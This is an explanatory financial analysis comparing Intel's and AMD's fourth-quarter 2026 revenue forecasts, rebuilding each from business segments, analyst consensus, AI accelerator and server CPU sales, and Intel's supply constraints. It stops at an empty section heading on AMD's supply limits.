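# Intel's fourth-quarter 2026 outlook compared with AMD's $17 billion guidance

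## The two forecasts and how to read them

Intel and AMD are American chip companies based in Santa Clara, California. Together they design nearly all x86 processors, which run most PCs and a large share of servers. Intel makes many of its chips in its own factories. AMD is fabless, meaning it pays other companies, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, to make the chips it designs. For decades Intel's sales were much higher than AMD's. AMD has been catching up because the companies building AI data centers are buying both its server processors and its AI accelerators, chips specialized for training and running AI models.

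AMD will overtake Intel in quarterly revenue if the forecasts both companies published in the autumn of 2026 hold. Intel expects fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). AMD expects about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Lisa Su Called the Market 'Short-Sighted' as AMD Crashed 17%*. Dina (2026), in *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time*, traced the comparison to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. As of December 6, 2026, the quarter has not ended, so nobody yet knows which company will have sold more.

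### The size of the gap

Intel gives its range in dollars, while AMD uses a percentage. Three percent of $17 billion is $0.51 billion, so the two forecasts compare in dollars as follows.

| Fourth-quarter 2026 revenue forecast | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion | $16.0 billion |
| AMD | $16.49 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.51 billion |

The two forecast ranges do not overlap, so Intel can stay ahead only if at least one company's sales fall outside its range. AMD's lead is $1.5 billion at the midpoints, or roughly 10% of Intel's expected sales. The lead would be about $0.5 billion if AMD finishes at the bottom of its range and Intel at the top, and about $2.5 billion in the opposite case.

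That guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because neither company says how likely its results are to fall within its range. Half a billion dollars is also only about 3% of what either company expects to sell, so two modest surprises in opposite directions would be enough to close the gap at its narrowest.

### When the companies published, and which weeks they mean

Intel published its forecast on Thursday, October 29, and Martin's *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (2026) was out by 5:52 that evening, Eastern time. AMD published its forecast after the US market closed on Tuesday, November 3, and MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026) described AMD's shares climbing in extended trading that evening. Much of the coverage of AMD is dated November 4 because it was published the day after the company reported. Tom's Hardware, for instance, published on Wednesday,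 November 4, and wrote that AMD had reported late on Tuesday.

The forecasts cover the same thirteen weeks. Both companies closed their third quarter on September 26, as Xinhua reported for Intel and Dina for AMD, and both end their fiscal year on the last Saturday of December, which is December 26 in 2026. Some chip companies keep other calendars (Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January), and a month's difference matters in a comparison when sales are growing this fast.

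AMD published its fourth-quarter 2025 results on February 3, 2026. On a similar timetable, the actual totals for the fourth quarter of 2026 would come out in early 2027.

### The terms in the forecasts

Companies call these forecasts guidance or outlook. Managers usually issue them with the previous quarter's results, when the next quarter is already well under way. Intel was 33 days into the 91-day quarter when it gave its range of $15 billion to $16 billion, and AMD was 38 days in when it gave its guidance. The forecasts therefore rest partly on orders and shipments that managers could already see. They are still uncertain, and Intel's releases carry the standard warning that actual results "may differ materially".

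The midpoint of the revenue range is $15.5 billion for Intel and $17 billion for AMD. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Intel explained that it calculates its profit outlook from the midpoint of its revenue range. Its profit forecast therefore corresponds to revenue of $15.5 billion, and pairing it with $16 billion would mix two scenarios.

Growth is the easiest part of the forecasts to misread, because Intel's forecast is a decline by one measure and an increase by another. Its midpoint is about 6% below the $16.51 billion it sold in the third quarter (the sequential change), but about 13% above the $13.7 billion it sold in the same quarter a year earlier (the year-over-year change). AMD's midpoint is an increase by both measures, about 27% sequentially and 66% year over year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%*.

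Intel sold 51% of Altera, a maker of programmable chips, on September 12, 2025 and stopped including Altera's sales in its revenue from that day. The third quarter of 2025 still included most of a quarter of Altera's sales, so the 21% growth Intel reported for the third quarter of 2026 slightly understates the growth of the businesses it kept. The 13% growth in Intel's fourth-quarter forecast needs no such correction because the fourth quarter of 2025 included no Altera revenue.

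Intel forecasts fourth-quarter earnings of $0.10 per share under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US accounting rules, and $0.25 on a non-GAAP basis. Non-GAAP results exclude items that a company considers unrepresentative, such as restructuring charges or pay in the form of shares. Excluding these items can also lower earnings. In the third quarter, Intel earned $0.60 per share under GAAP and $0.52 on a non-GAAP basis. The gap was far larger in the second quarter, for which Intel (2026) reported a GAAP loss of $2.16 per share and a non-GAAP profit of $0.42.

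The difference between GAAP and non-GAAP accounting doesn't affect the comparison between Intel's $15.5 billion and AMD's $17 billion, because Intel gives the same revenue figure under both and AMD also gives a single figure. A comparison of profits is meaningful only if both companies' figures are GAAP or both are non-GAAP.

A segment is a business line whose revenue a company reports separately. The headline forecasts are totals across all segments, and those segments differ a good deal. Data center products brought in $8.5 billion of AMD's third-quarter revenue and $7.3 billion of Intel's. Intel's segment revenues add up to more than its total revenue because its manufacturing arm, Intel Foundry, sells mainly to Intel's own product segments. Intel subtracts these internal sales, which it calls intersegment eliminations, to get its total. Its forecast of $15 billion to $16 billion therefore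 counts only money from outside customers, and in that respect is comparable with AMD's $17 billion.

### How recent the change is

In 2025, Intel's revenue was $52.9 billion, about one and a half times AMD's $34.6 billion, which AMD (2026) announced as a record. In the third quarter of 2026, Intel's revenue was $16.51 billion and AMD's was $13.38 billion, a lead of $3.1 billion for Intel.

Tom's Hardware wrote that in the fourth quarter AMD would be ahead of Intel for the first time. Readers can check this claim against the companies' own results. The totals for the third quarter of 2025 come from Intel (2025) and AMD (2025), and AMD's totals for the first half of 2026 come from its first- and second-quarter releases.

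| Quarter | Intel revenue | AMD revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $13.7 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $13.7 billion | $10.3 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $11.7–12.7 billion (guidance) | $10.3 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $16.1 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Fourth quarter 2026 (forecast) | $15–16 billion | $16.5–17.5 billion |

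For the first quarter of 2026, the table shows Intel's guidance instead of its result. The gap between the two companies is narrowest in that quarter, but AMD could have come out ahead only if Intel had missed the bottom of its range by $1.4 billion. If that had happened, reporters would hardly have described the fourth quarter as the first time AMD would pass Intel. Lilly (2026), in *AMD On Pace To Top Intel In Revenue For First Time*, stated in November that AMD had not yet passed Intel.

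AMD did not have higher quarterly revenue than Intel in any quarter before the third quarter of 2025. AMD's revenue that quarter was a record $9.2 billion, so it could have led earlier only if Intel's revenue had been below that. Intel last had a quarter that small in 2009, when AMD was a fraction of its size.

AMD's growth accounts for most of the expected reversal. From the third quarter to the midpoints of the fourth-quarter forecasts, the balance between the companies shifts by $4.6 billion, because AMD expects an increase of $3.6 billion and Intel expects a decline of $1.0 billion. If Intel repeated its third quarter, AMD would still pass it by less than half a billion dollars at $17 billion, and the two would be practically level at the bottom of AMD's range.

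Intel would still sell more than AMD over the full year, even if AMD leads in the fourth quarter. If AMD reaches the midpoint of its guidance, its 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion, close to what Intel sold in all of 2025. Intel's second and third quarters, together with its fourth-quarter midpoint, already add up to $48 billion, and adding its first-quarter guidance brings the full-year total to around $60 billion.

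### What analysts had expected

Consensus is the average of analysts' forecasts, compiled by a data firm. Before AMD reported, the consensus for its fourth quarter was $16.2 billion, according to LSEG figures cited by Dina. For Intel it was $17.1 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026). Analysts had therefore expected Intel to stay ahead by about $0.9 billion. AMD's midpoint came in $0.8 billion above its consensus, and Intel's came in $1.6 billion below. AMD accounts for most of the reversal when the forecasts are compared with the third quarter, but Intel's shortfall contributed twice as much as AMD's gain when they are compared with consensus.

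Martin gave a much lower consensus for Intel, $15.61 billion, which would mean the forecast missed expectations by only $0.1 billion. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026) also put expectations at about $17 billion, and such a small miss would be a strange reason for the shares to fall that far.

Intel's shares closed almost 29% lower on Friday, October 30, at $65.76, compared with the 16% drop Martin had reported in after-hours trading. AMD's shares rose about 1% in the first session after its results, from the $483.90 shown in FinancialContent's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026) to a close of $488.78 on November 4. Their 17% fall on November 5 was a separate event, during a rout in chip stocks that Moadel (2026), in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks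 Rebound*, attributed to political fear. By November 9, AMD's shares had closed at $508.58, above their level before the rout.

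## Rebuilding each forecast from its business lines

A company's revenue forecast is the sum of its segment forecasts, but neither Intel nor AMD gave a figure for every segment. Intel quantified the expected fall in its PC business. AMD gave a total and said that its data center business would grow faster. The other figures have to come from subtraction, and the last one calculated includes the errors in all the others.

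### Intel's forecast

Intel's total third-quarter revenue was $16.513 billion. EconoTimes' *Intel Forecasts Fourth-Quarter EPS Below Consensus After Q3 Beat* (2026) gives $8.097 billion for the Client Computing and Physical AI Group (CCPG), which mainly sells PC processors, and $7.318 billion for Data Center and AI (DCAI), which mainly sells Xeon server processors. Together, these two segments, which Intel calls Intel Products, brought in $15.4 billion, and everything else brought in $1.1 billion.

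*Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) shows that Intel Foundry alone had $6.7 billion in revenue, but that Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of internal sales to reach its company-wide total. If nearly all of those internal sales were Foundry's, about $0.4 billion of its revenue came from outside customers. Intel's smaller businesses would then account for the other $0.7 billion.

Of Intel's business lines, PCs have the best-documented fourth-quarter forecast. *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports from the company's earnings call that Intel expects client sales to fall by 20% from the third quarter. A fall of exactly 20% would reduce CCPG's revenue by $1.6 billion, to about $6.5 billion. A fall of 21% or 22% would reduce it to $6.4 billion or slightly less.

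At the midpoint of $15.5 billion, that leaves $9.0 billion for DCAI and everything else. Those businesses brought in $8.4 billion in the third quarter, so they have to grow by about $0.6 billion, or 7%. This calculation uses two numbers that Intel gave and doesn't depend on how the $9.0 billion is split.

The split among business lines is less certain. A mid-teens growth rate is circulating for DCAI, but Martin's account of the call includes no percentage for the segment, so this figure is weaker evidence than the one for PCs. Growth of 15% would take DCAI to about $8.4 billion, leaving only $0.6 billion for everything else, roughly half of what those businesses brought in the quarter before.

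That drop is probably not all real. If DCAI grows by 15%, client sales fall by 20% and everything else stays at $1.1 billion, the total is $16.0 billion, the top of Intel's range. The three assumptions therefore fit the forecast range but not its midpoint. Rounding could also explain much of the drop. If DCAI grows by 13% and client sales fall by 22%, about $0.9 billion is left for everything else at the midpoint.

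Foundry's outside sales or one of the smaller businesses could still shrink, but only a steep fall would remove $0.5 billion in thirteen weeks. The $0.6 billion is best treated as a remainder, not as Intel's forecast for those businesses.

If everything else instead holds at $1.1 billion, DCAI comes to $7.9 billion at the midpoint, an increase of 8%. A reasonable range for DCAI is therefore $7.9 billion to $8.4 billion. Anywhere in that range, Intel would sell more to data centers than to PC makers, whereas CCPG was ahead by $0.8 billion in the third quarter.

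### AMD's forecast

AMD has no factories selling to its other segments, so the revenues of its three business lines add up to its total revenue without any subtraction. In the third quarter, according to 凤凰网, Data Center brought in $8.546 billion, Client and Gaming $3.722 billion, and Embedded $1.109 billion. Within Client and Gaming, $2.949 billion came from PC processors and $0.773 billion from gaming products. Embedded sells chips for other companies' equipment, such as cars, aircraft and communications gear.

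AMD's November 3 outlook covers total revenue, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) and operating expenses, but it doesn't divide the $17 billion by segment. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, attributed the expected growth to "strong demand across our Data Center portfolio" (quoted in Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*).

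On the earnings call, AMD chief executive Lisa Su said she expects Data Center growth to accelerate in the fourth quarter and the segment's full-year revenue to more than double from 2025, according to the Chinese translation in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD also expects AI accelerators to bring in more revenue than server processors for the first time, according to the headline of 网易's *AMD电话会* (2026). These forecasts give a direction and a minimum for the segment, but no dollar amount.

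AMD's Client and Gaming segment and its Embedded segment together brought in $4.8 billion in the third quarter. If they bring in the same amount in the fourth, Data Center revenue has to reach about $12.2 billion for AMD to hit $17 billion. That would be $3.6 billion, or 42%, more than in the third quarter.

Recent results give the flat assumption some support. AMD (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $11.536 billion, and Data Center accounted for 58.2% of it by Blackwood's figures, so the other segments brought in $4.82 billion. They brought in $4.83 billion in the third quarter, as growth in Embedded offset a 3% decline in Client and Gaming.

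But the PC market has since weakened. Su said that sales of PCs to end customers slowed late in the third quarter and that AMD was keeping its own shipments in line with them. If AMD's PC processor revenue fell by 20%, as Intel expects for its own, AMD would lose $0.6 billion, and Data Center revenue would have to reach $12.8 billion to make up for it. Embedded is a small segment, so 10% growth there would offset only $0.1 billion of this. So the $12.2 billion estimate for Data Center is more likely to be too low than too high, if AMD reaches its midpoint.

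Su's statement about the full year allows a separate check. Data Center revenue was $16.6 billion in 2025, including $5.4 billion in the fourth quarter, so doubling the annual total would take a little over $33 billion. The second and third quarters of 2026 brought in $15.3 billion, which leaves about $18 billion for the first and fourth quarters combined.

Su also said that the segment's quarter-over-quarter growth had accelerated throughout 2026. Revenue rose from $5.4 billion to $6.7 billion over the first two quarters of the year. If growth was faster in the second quarter than in the first, first-quarter revenue was at most about $6.0 billion. That leaves at least $12 billion for the fourth quarter, which is close to the $12.2 billion calculated by subtraction, even though this estimate doesn't use the $17 billion forecast.

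A 42% increase would be large for one quarter, even for Data Center, which grew 27% in the quarter before. If Data Center repeated that 27% and the other segments stayed flat, AMD's revenue would be about $15.7 billion, well below its guidance but slightly above the midpoint of Intel's.

### Both forecasts line by line

The table uses a 15% increase for DCAI, a 20% decrease for CCPG and no change in AMD's two smaller segments. Amounts are in billions of dollars. Because they are rounded, some changes don't exactly match the figures beside them.

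| Segment | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Change | Where the fourth-quarter figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel: DCAI | 7.3 | 8.4 | +1.1 | Assumed growth in the mid-teens |
| Intel: CCPG | 8.1 | 6.5 | −1.6 | Intel's guidance for client sales |
| Intel: everything else | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | Remainder |
| **Intel: total** | **16.5** | **15.5** | **−1.0** | **Midpoint of Intel's guidance** |
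| AMD: Data Center | 8.5 | 12.2 | +3.6 | Remainder |
| AMD: Client and Gaming | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 | Assumed flat |
| AMD: Embedded | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | Assumed flat |
| **AMD: total** | **13.4** | **17.0** | **+3.6** | **Midpoint of AMD's guidance** |

Only three of the fourth-quarter figures come from the companies: the two totals and the fall in Intel's client sales. AMD's remainder is more reliable than Intel's because it is much larger. An error of $0.3 billion in the other lines would change AMD's remainder by about 2% and Intel's by half.

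On these figures, Data Center would make up 72% of AMD's revenue in the fourth quarter. It made up 64% in the third quarter and 47% a year earlier, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). DCAI's share of Intel's revenue would also rise, from 44% to 54%, but partly because Intel's total revenue would shrink.

### Where the $4.6 billion swing comes from

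The $4.6 billion swing toward AMD consists of $3.6 billion of growth at AMD and a $1.0 billion decline at Intel. Intel's PC business shrinks by more than $1.0 billion, but growth in servers offsets part of that decline.

Comparing the companies by type of business is more informative, so the table below uses the same estimates to match each Intel line with its nearest counterpart at AMD.

| Type of business | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Shift toward AMD |
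|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | AMD ahead by $1.2 billion | AMD ahead by $3.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| PCs and gaming | Intel ahead by $4.4 billion | Intel ahead by $2.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Everything else | About level | AMD ahead by $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Total** | **Intel ahead by $3.1 billion** | **AMD ahead by $1.5 billion** | **$4.6 billion** |

Data centers account for a little over half of the swing, and PCs for about a third. Intel would still sell far more PC chips than AMD, so AMD's overall lead depends on its data center lead being larger than Intel's PC lead.

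The shares depend on the assumptions, and both doubtful assumptions understate the role of data centers. If Intel's other businesses stay at $1.1 billion, the shift in the "everything else" row disappears and the data center shift grows to $3.0 billion. If AMD's PC processor revenue also falls by 20%, another $0.6 billion moves from the PC row to the data center row, bringing data centers to $3.6 billion of the $4.6 billion total.

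### What would have kept Intel ahead

Intel's managers named several problems that reduced the forecast, and two of them have dollar amounts that can be added back to it. One is the PC slowdown caused by a worldwide shortage of memory chips. The other is the shutdown of an Intel factory in Israel after a fatal explosion in October.

If client sales had stayed at their third-quarter level, Intel's midpoint would be $1.6 billion higher, at about $17.1 billion. That is effectively level with AMD's $17 billion, because the $0.1 billion difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either forecast.

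However, this calculation leaves AMD's $17 billion forecast unchanged, which favors Intel. AMD also sells PC processors, and its forecast presumably allows for some weakness in that market. If AMD had assumed a 20% fall in its own PC sales, a steady PC market would raise its forecast to about $17.6 billion and put it ahead again by half a billion dollars. The PC slowdown therefore explains part of AMD's expected lead, but whether it explains all of it depends on how much of the slowdown AMD has already included in its forecast.

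The factory shutdown matters much less. David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, told Reuters it could cost about $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter and a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027, according to a headline summary by EconoTimes. Adding back $300 million raises Intel's midpoint to about $15.8 billion, still $1.2 billion below AMD's.

*Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* (Wheatley, 2026) put the cost at $600 million over two quarters, so not all of it belongs in the fourth quarter. Even adding the full amount would bring Intel to only $16.1 billion, below the bottom of AMD's range.

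Without either problem, the midpoint of Intel's forecast would be about $17.4 billion, higher than AMD's forecast of $17 billion if that stayed the same. Nearly all of the increase would come from PCs.

The effect of limited server supply on Intel's sales is harder to estimate. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said on the call that Intel could not meet demand for its server processors, partly because of manufacturing yields and a shortage of packaging materials. Martin's account gives no dollar figure for the lost sales. To match AMD, Intel would have needed another $1.5 billion of server sales on top of any growth already in its forecast. That is about a fifth of DCAI's third-quarter sales.

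### If both companies had met consensus

Further consensus figures confirm that analysts had expected Intel to stay ahead of AMD. EconoTimes put the average forecast for Intel's fourth-quarter revenue at $17.018 billion, and Wheatley at $17.1 billion. For AMD, LSEG's average was $16.2 billion and Bloomberg's was $16.3 billion, as EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts $17 Billion Quarter as Data-Center Growth Counters PC Slump* (2026) reported. Data firms don't all survey the same analysts, so differences of $0.1 billion are normal.

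If both companies had matched these averages, Intel would have led by $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion. The consensus for Intel is almost the same as the $17.1 billion Intel would have reached with steady PC sales. This suggests that analysts had not allowed for a PC decline close to 20%, although they could have reached the same total with a different mix of segments.

Intel's third-quarter results support that reading. EconoTimes reported that CCPG's revenue was 8.9% below consensus and DCAI's was 11.1% above it. Analysts had therefore expected about $8.9 billion from PCs and $6.6 billion from data centers. The two errors nearly canceled out, and Intel's total beat the consensus by only $0.1 billion. A forecaster who looked only at the total would have missed that PC revenue was $0.8 billion lower than analysts had expected. Intel's fourth-quarter forecast had PC revenue falling by a fifth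 from that lower level.

Intel also forecast less profit than analysts expected, with non-GAAP earnings of $0.25 per share compared with their $0.43, and a non-GAAP gross margin of 38% compared with their 42.5%. The lower sales probably explain part of the margin shortfall, because many of Intel's factory costs, such as equipment it has already bought, stay the same when it sells fewer chips.

Martin's *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short* gives a consensus of $15.61 billion for Intel, the one published figure that would overturn the comparison. If that figure were right, analysts would have expected AMD to pass Intel before either company published a forecast.

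The figure is very likely wrong, as the steep fall in Intel's shares suggested. It is $1.4 billion below the consensus in the other reports, far more than the usual difference between data firms, and Martin doesn't name the firm that compiled it. In the same article, Martin wrote that Intel's third-quarter earnings of 52 cents per share beat the average estimate by 18 cents. That implies a consensus of 34 cents, which is also lower than the 39 cents EconoTimes gave and the 40 cents Wheatley gave.

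An out-of-date average could explain both differences, but not why Martin's fourth-quarter earnings consensus of 44 cents is within a cent of everyone else's. The source of the error is therefore unclear, but the range to use is $17.0 billion to $17.1 billion.

EconoTimes' article on Intel mentions a Goldman Sachs estimate of $17.027 billion, which is easy to mistake for a fourth-quarter forecast because it nearly matches that quarter's consensus of $17.018 billion. Goldman's estimate was for the third quarter, when Intel's revenue came in about $0.5 billion lower.

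## Data center sales: AI accelerators and server processors

A year before these forecasts, Intel and AMD had almost the same data center sales. In the third quarter of 2025, Intel's DCAI segment had revenue of $4.1 billion, according to HotHardware's *Intel Rides AI Wave To Strong Q3 Earnings*, and AMD's Data Center segment had $4.3 billion. Over the next year, DCAI's revenue rose by $3.2 billion, or 78%, Intel's fastest data center growth in 15 years, while AMD's rose by $4.2 billion, or 97%.

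The gap between the two data center businesses widens considerably in the fourth quarter. On the earnings call, Jean Hu gave more detail than AMD's written outlook, saying she expects Data Center revenue to rise about 50% from the third quarter, to roughly $12.8 billion, according to TechRadar's *AMD says it will outsell Intel for the first time*. The earlier estimate of $12.2 billion, reached by subtraction, was too low because it assumed PC and gaming sales would stay flat, but Hu expects them to fall by more than 20%.

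Based on Hu's figure, AMD's data center segment would add $4.3 billion in sales in one quarter, compared with $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion for Intel's DCAI. Most of the difference comes from AI accelerators, which AMD now sells in volume and Intel hardly sells.

### EPYC and Instinct

AMD's Data Center segment has two main product lines. EPYC chips are general-purpose server processors (CPUs) that run operating systems, databases and ordinary programs. Instinct chips are AI accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) adapted to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most of the work in training or running an AI model is this kind of arithmetic.

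AMD reports one revenue figure for the whole segment, so outsiders have to infer the split from executives' comments. According to Kovar, Lisa Su said that sales of EPYC server CPUs to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in the third quarter. The segment grew 97%, so the rest of it, mostly Instinct, must have grown more slowly, though Instinct sales still set a record.

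Hu expects fourth-quarter accelerator sales to exceed server CPU sales for the first time, and by a wide margin, according to TechRadar.

That statement limits the possible sales of both products. If accelerators had never outsold CPUs before, CPUs made up at least half of the segment's $8.5 billion in the third quarter. They will make up less than half of the fourth quarter's $12.8 billion if accelerators do outsell them. The table also assumes that AMD's CPU sales don't fall between the two quarters, a fairly safe assumption given the demand Su described.

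| Revenue, in billions of dollars | Third quarter 2026 | Fourth quarter 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD server CPUs | At least 4.3 | 4.3 to 6.4 |
| AMD accelerators | At most 4.3 | 6.4 to 8.5 |
| Intel DCAI, all products | 7.3 | 7.9 to 8.4 |

These limits are slightly imprecise because the segment also includes some smaller products, such as networking chips, and because AMD may count the EPYC processors in racks of its newest accelerators as AI revenue. Those CPUs are probably a small part of a rack's price, since each rack holds four accelerators for every CPU.

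The top of AMD's range for server CPU revenue is $1.5 billion below the bottom of the range for Intel's DCAI revenue. Intel would therefore still be the larger seller of server CPUs, unless DCAI's other products bring in more than $1.5 billion.

Excluding accelerators, AMD's fourth-quarter revenue would be between $8.5 billion and $10.6 billion, at least $4.9 billion below the midpoint of Intel's outlook. AMD's expected lead is therefore poor evidence that EPYC has beaten Xeon, although the subtraction doesn't account for the extra money and manufacturing capacity AMD would have had for CPUs if it made no accelerators.

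AMD's accelerator revenue has to rise by at least $2.1 billion, or 50%, in one quarter for Hu's forecasts to come true. If CPU sales stay flat, it has to rise by the full $4.3 billion.

### The Helios ramp

Most of that increase has to come from Helios, a complete rack-sized AI system. Each rack contains 72 Instinct MI455X accelerators and 18 sixth-generation EPYC processors, code-named Venice, according to AMD's July 23 launch announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026). AMD's Pensando networking chips connect the accelerators to one another and the rack to other racks, and its ROCm software lets AI programs run on the accelerators.

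Large AI models are too big for one accelerator, so engineers spread each model over many accelerators, which must constantly exchange data. They can do this faster in a rack designed as one machine than in separate servers. Nvidia, the market leader, already sells such racks, and Helios is AMD's first.

AMD estimates that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per dollar than Nvidia's competing Vera Rubin rack. The estimate warrants some caution because it comes from AMD's own laboratory and relies on projected prices, and the customer list is better evidence of demand.

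Su said that AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online. Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X accelerators in Helios racks. Buyers measure orders this large by the electricity the equipment draws, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In July, OpenAI expected to start using Helios in the fourth quarter and to speed up its deployments during 2027.

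These are early installations. According to *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026), Su said customers were already running their latest models on Helios, while Reuters described Meta as testing its first systems. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company might run a real model on a few racks to decide how to use many more.

Several server makers, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, are due to start shipping Helios systems in the fourth quarter. Su expects customers to install far more racks as a result, but she didn't say how many. AMD's inventory has grown to $11.5 billion, mainly to supply the data center business, according to 东方财富网. That stock makes a sales jump of several billion dollars in one quarter more believable, although the total also includes unfinished products and chips for other markets.

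Revenue and deployments can also rise at different times, because a chip company generally records a sale when the customer takes control of the product, which can be weeks before anyone switches it on. If a December delivery is late, its revenue could therefore move into 2027, while a delay in connecting power at the customer's site might not affect fourth-quarter revenue.

AMD also sells a rack design called Helion, which uses Venice processors and can be built without accelerators. An all-CPU Helion rack holds up to 144 Venice processors, eight times as many as a Helios rack. The two names are easy to mix up. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, wrote that Meta's first "Helion" racks were running, but Dina and AMD identify them as Helios.

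Venice will probably add little to AMD's fourth-quarter revenue. AMD began shipping it for revenue in the third quarter, and the first systems from server makers are due in the fourth. Cloud companies are installing it now but plan to rent it out from early 2027, and TechRadar notes that the full range won't ship until 2027. Most EPYC revenue in the quarter will therefore likely come from the previous generation, Turin.

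### What Intel's segment contains

Besides Xeon processors, DCAI includes custom chips (ASICs) that Intel designs for individual customers. Martin reported that revenue from these chips more than doubled over the year but gave no dollar amount. Because that exceeds DCAI's overall growth of 78%, the rest of DCAI grew a little more slowly than 78%.

AI accelerators contribute very little to Intel's sales. Its earlier accelerator line, Gaudi, missed its 2024 sales target of just $500 million. Its next data center GPU, formerly code-named Crescent Island, is not yet on sale. So however well Intel runs its factories, it has no product that could match a $2 billion increase in accelerator revenue this quarter.

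Intel has also changed what it counts in its data center segment, DCAI, which affects a milestone often cited in comparisons of the two companies. According to TechRadar, AMD's data center segment first outsold Intel's in the third quarter of 2024, at $3.5 billion against $3.3 billion. But HotHardware reported that DCAI's revenue slipped 1% to $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which implies about $4.1 billion a year earlier, not $3.3 billion.

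Intel has probably moved other products into DCAI since then and restated the older figures. Under the newer definition, Intel was still ahead in that quarter of 2024. The change doesn't affect the 78% growth rate, which is consistent with an increase from $4.1 billion to $7.3 billion.

### Why AI agents need more CPUs

AI agents have recently drawn more interest to CPUs, which had seemed like the less exciting part of an AI data center. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the errors.

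The model that controls an AI agent runs on accelerators, but most of the agent's steps are ordinary computing that runs on CPUs, such as searching a database, opening a web page, or compiling and running code. A chatbot needs little of this to answer one question, but an agent may run hundreds of such operations before it finishes, and a company may have thousands of agents working at once.

The tools an agent uses run more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, but the large model behind it does not. Wheatley's explanation for the demand, that agents run more efficiently on CPUs, is therefore only partly true. If the model also ran more efficiently on CPUs, demand for agents would reduce accelerator sales, but AMD is selling record amounts of both accelerators and CPUs.

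Every group of accelerators also needs a host CPU to prepare data and distribute work. OpenAI chose AMD's Turin CPU as the host for its first custom accelerators, so AMD can earn CPU revenue even when a customer uses accelerators that AMD didn't make.

Server CPU sales have room to grow if data centers use more CPUs per accelerator. A Helios rack has 18 CPUs and 72 GPUs, or one CPU for every four GPUs. An executive at an Intel systems partner told Martin that autonomous agents are creating a need for one CPU per GPU. At that ratio, a Helios rack would need 72 CPUs, four times as many as it has. The executive said the partner's own business customers were not yet building data centers of this kind, so for now the demand comes mainly from the largest cloud and AI companies.

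To show how quickly it is arriving, Su said more than 10 million people activated Muse, Meta's personal agent, in its first six weeks. She expects the server CPU market to reach about $220 billion a year by 2030. AMD has an interest in a high estimate, but Intel's managers also say demand exceeds what they can supply.

### What stops Intel from selling more

Intel could sell more Xeons than it can make. On the October earnings call, Lip-Bu Tan named three causes of the shortage, only one of which was an accident.

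The first is Intel 3, the manufacturing process Intel uses for much of its current Xeon 6 line. Tan said that yield and cycle time were holding back output. Yield is the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, and cycle time is how long a wafer takes to pass through the factory. If yield rises from 60% to 66%, for example, the factory produces 10% more usable chips with the same machines. Tan said both were improving, but that he was "demanding significant execution from the team".

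Intel is also short of substrates, the layered boards that sit under a chip and connect it to the rest of the computer. Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ processors consist of several pieces of silicon, which Intel joins through small bridges embedded in the substrate, a method called EMIB. EMIB requires an advanced type of organic substrate, which Tan said is in short supply across the industry. Better yields can't solve the shortage, because Intel can't sell a working chip without a substrate.

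An explosion on October 14 at Fab 28, Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers. The plant stayed shut for around two weeks. Intel expects to lose roughly $300 million in fourth-quarter revenue, nearly all of it from server chips made on its older 10-nanometer process, according to TechRadar.

Intel's guidance already includes this loss. DCAI would otherwise have grown by about $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion in the quarter, so the shutdown removed roughly a fifth to a third of the increase.

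The executive who spoke to Martin had seen no shortage, and suspected that manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro had already secured enough processors for ordinary business customers. By this account, the unmet demand comes mostly from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers and will buy almost any quantity on offer. This fits Tan's description and suggests that Intel could sell any extra supply quickly.

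Intel raised $20 billion by selling new shares in August, and it plans to invest more in factories and order more components over the next several quarters. These steps can't help the fourth quarter much, because new equipment takes far longer than a quarter to install and bring into use.

### AMD's supply limits

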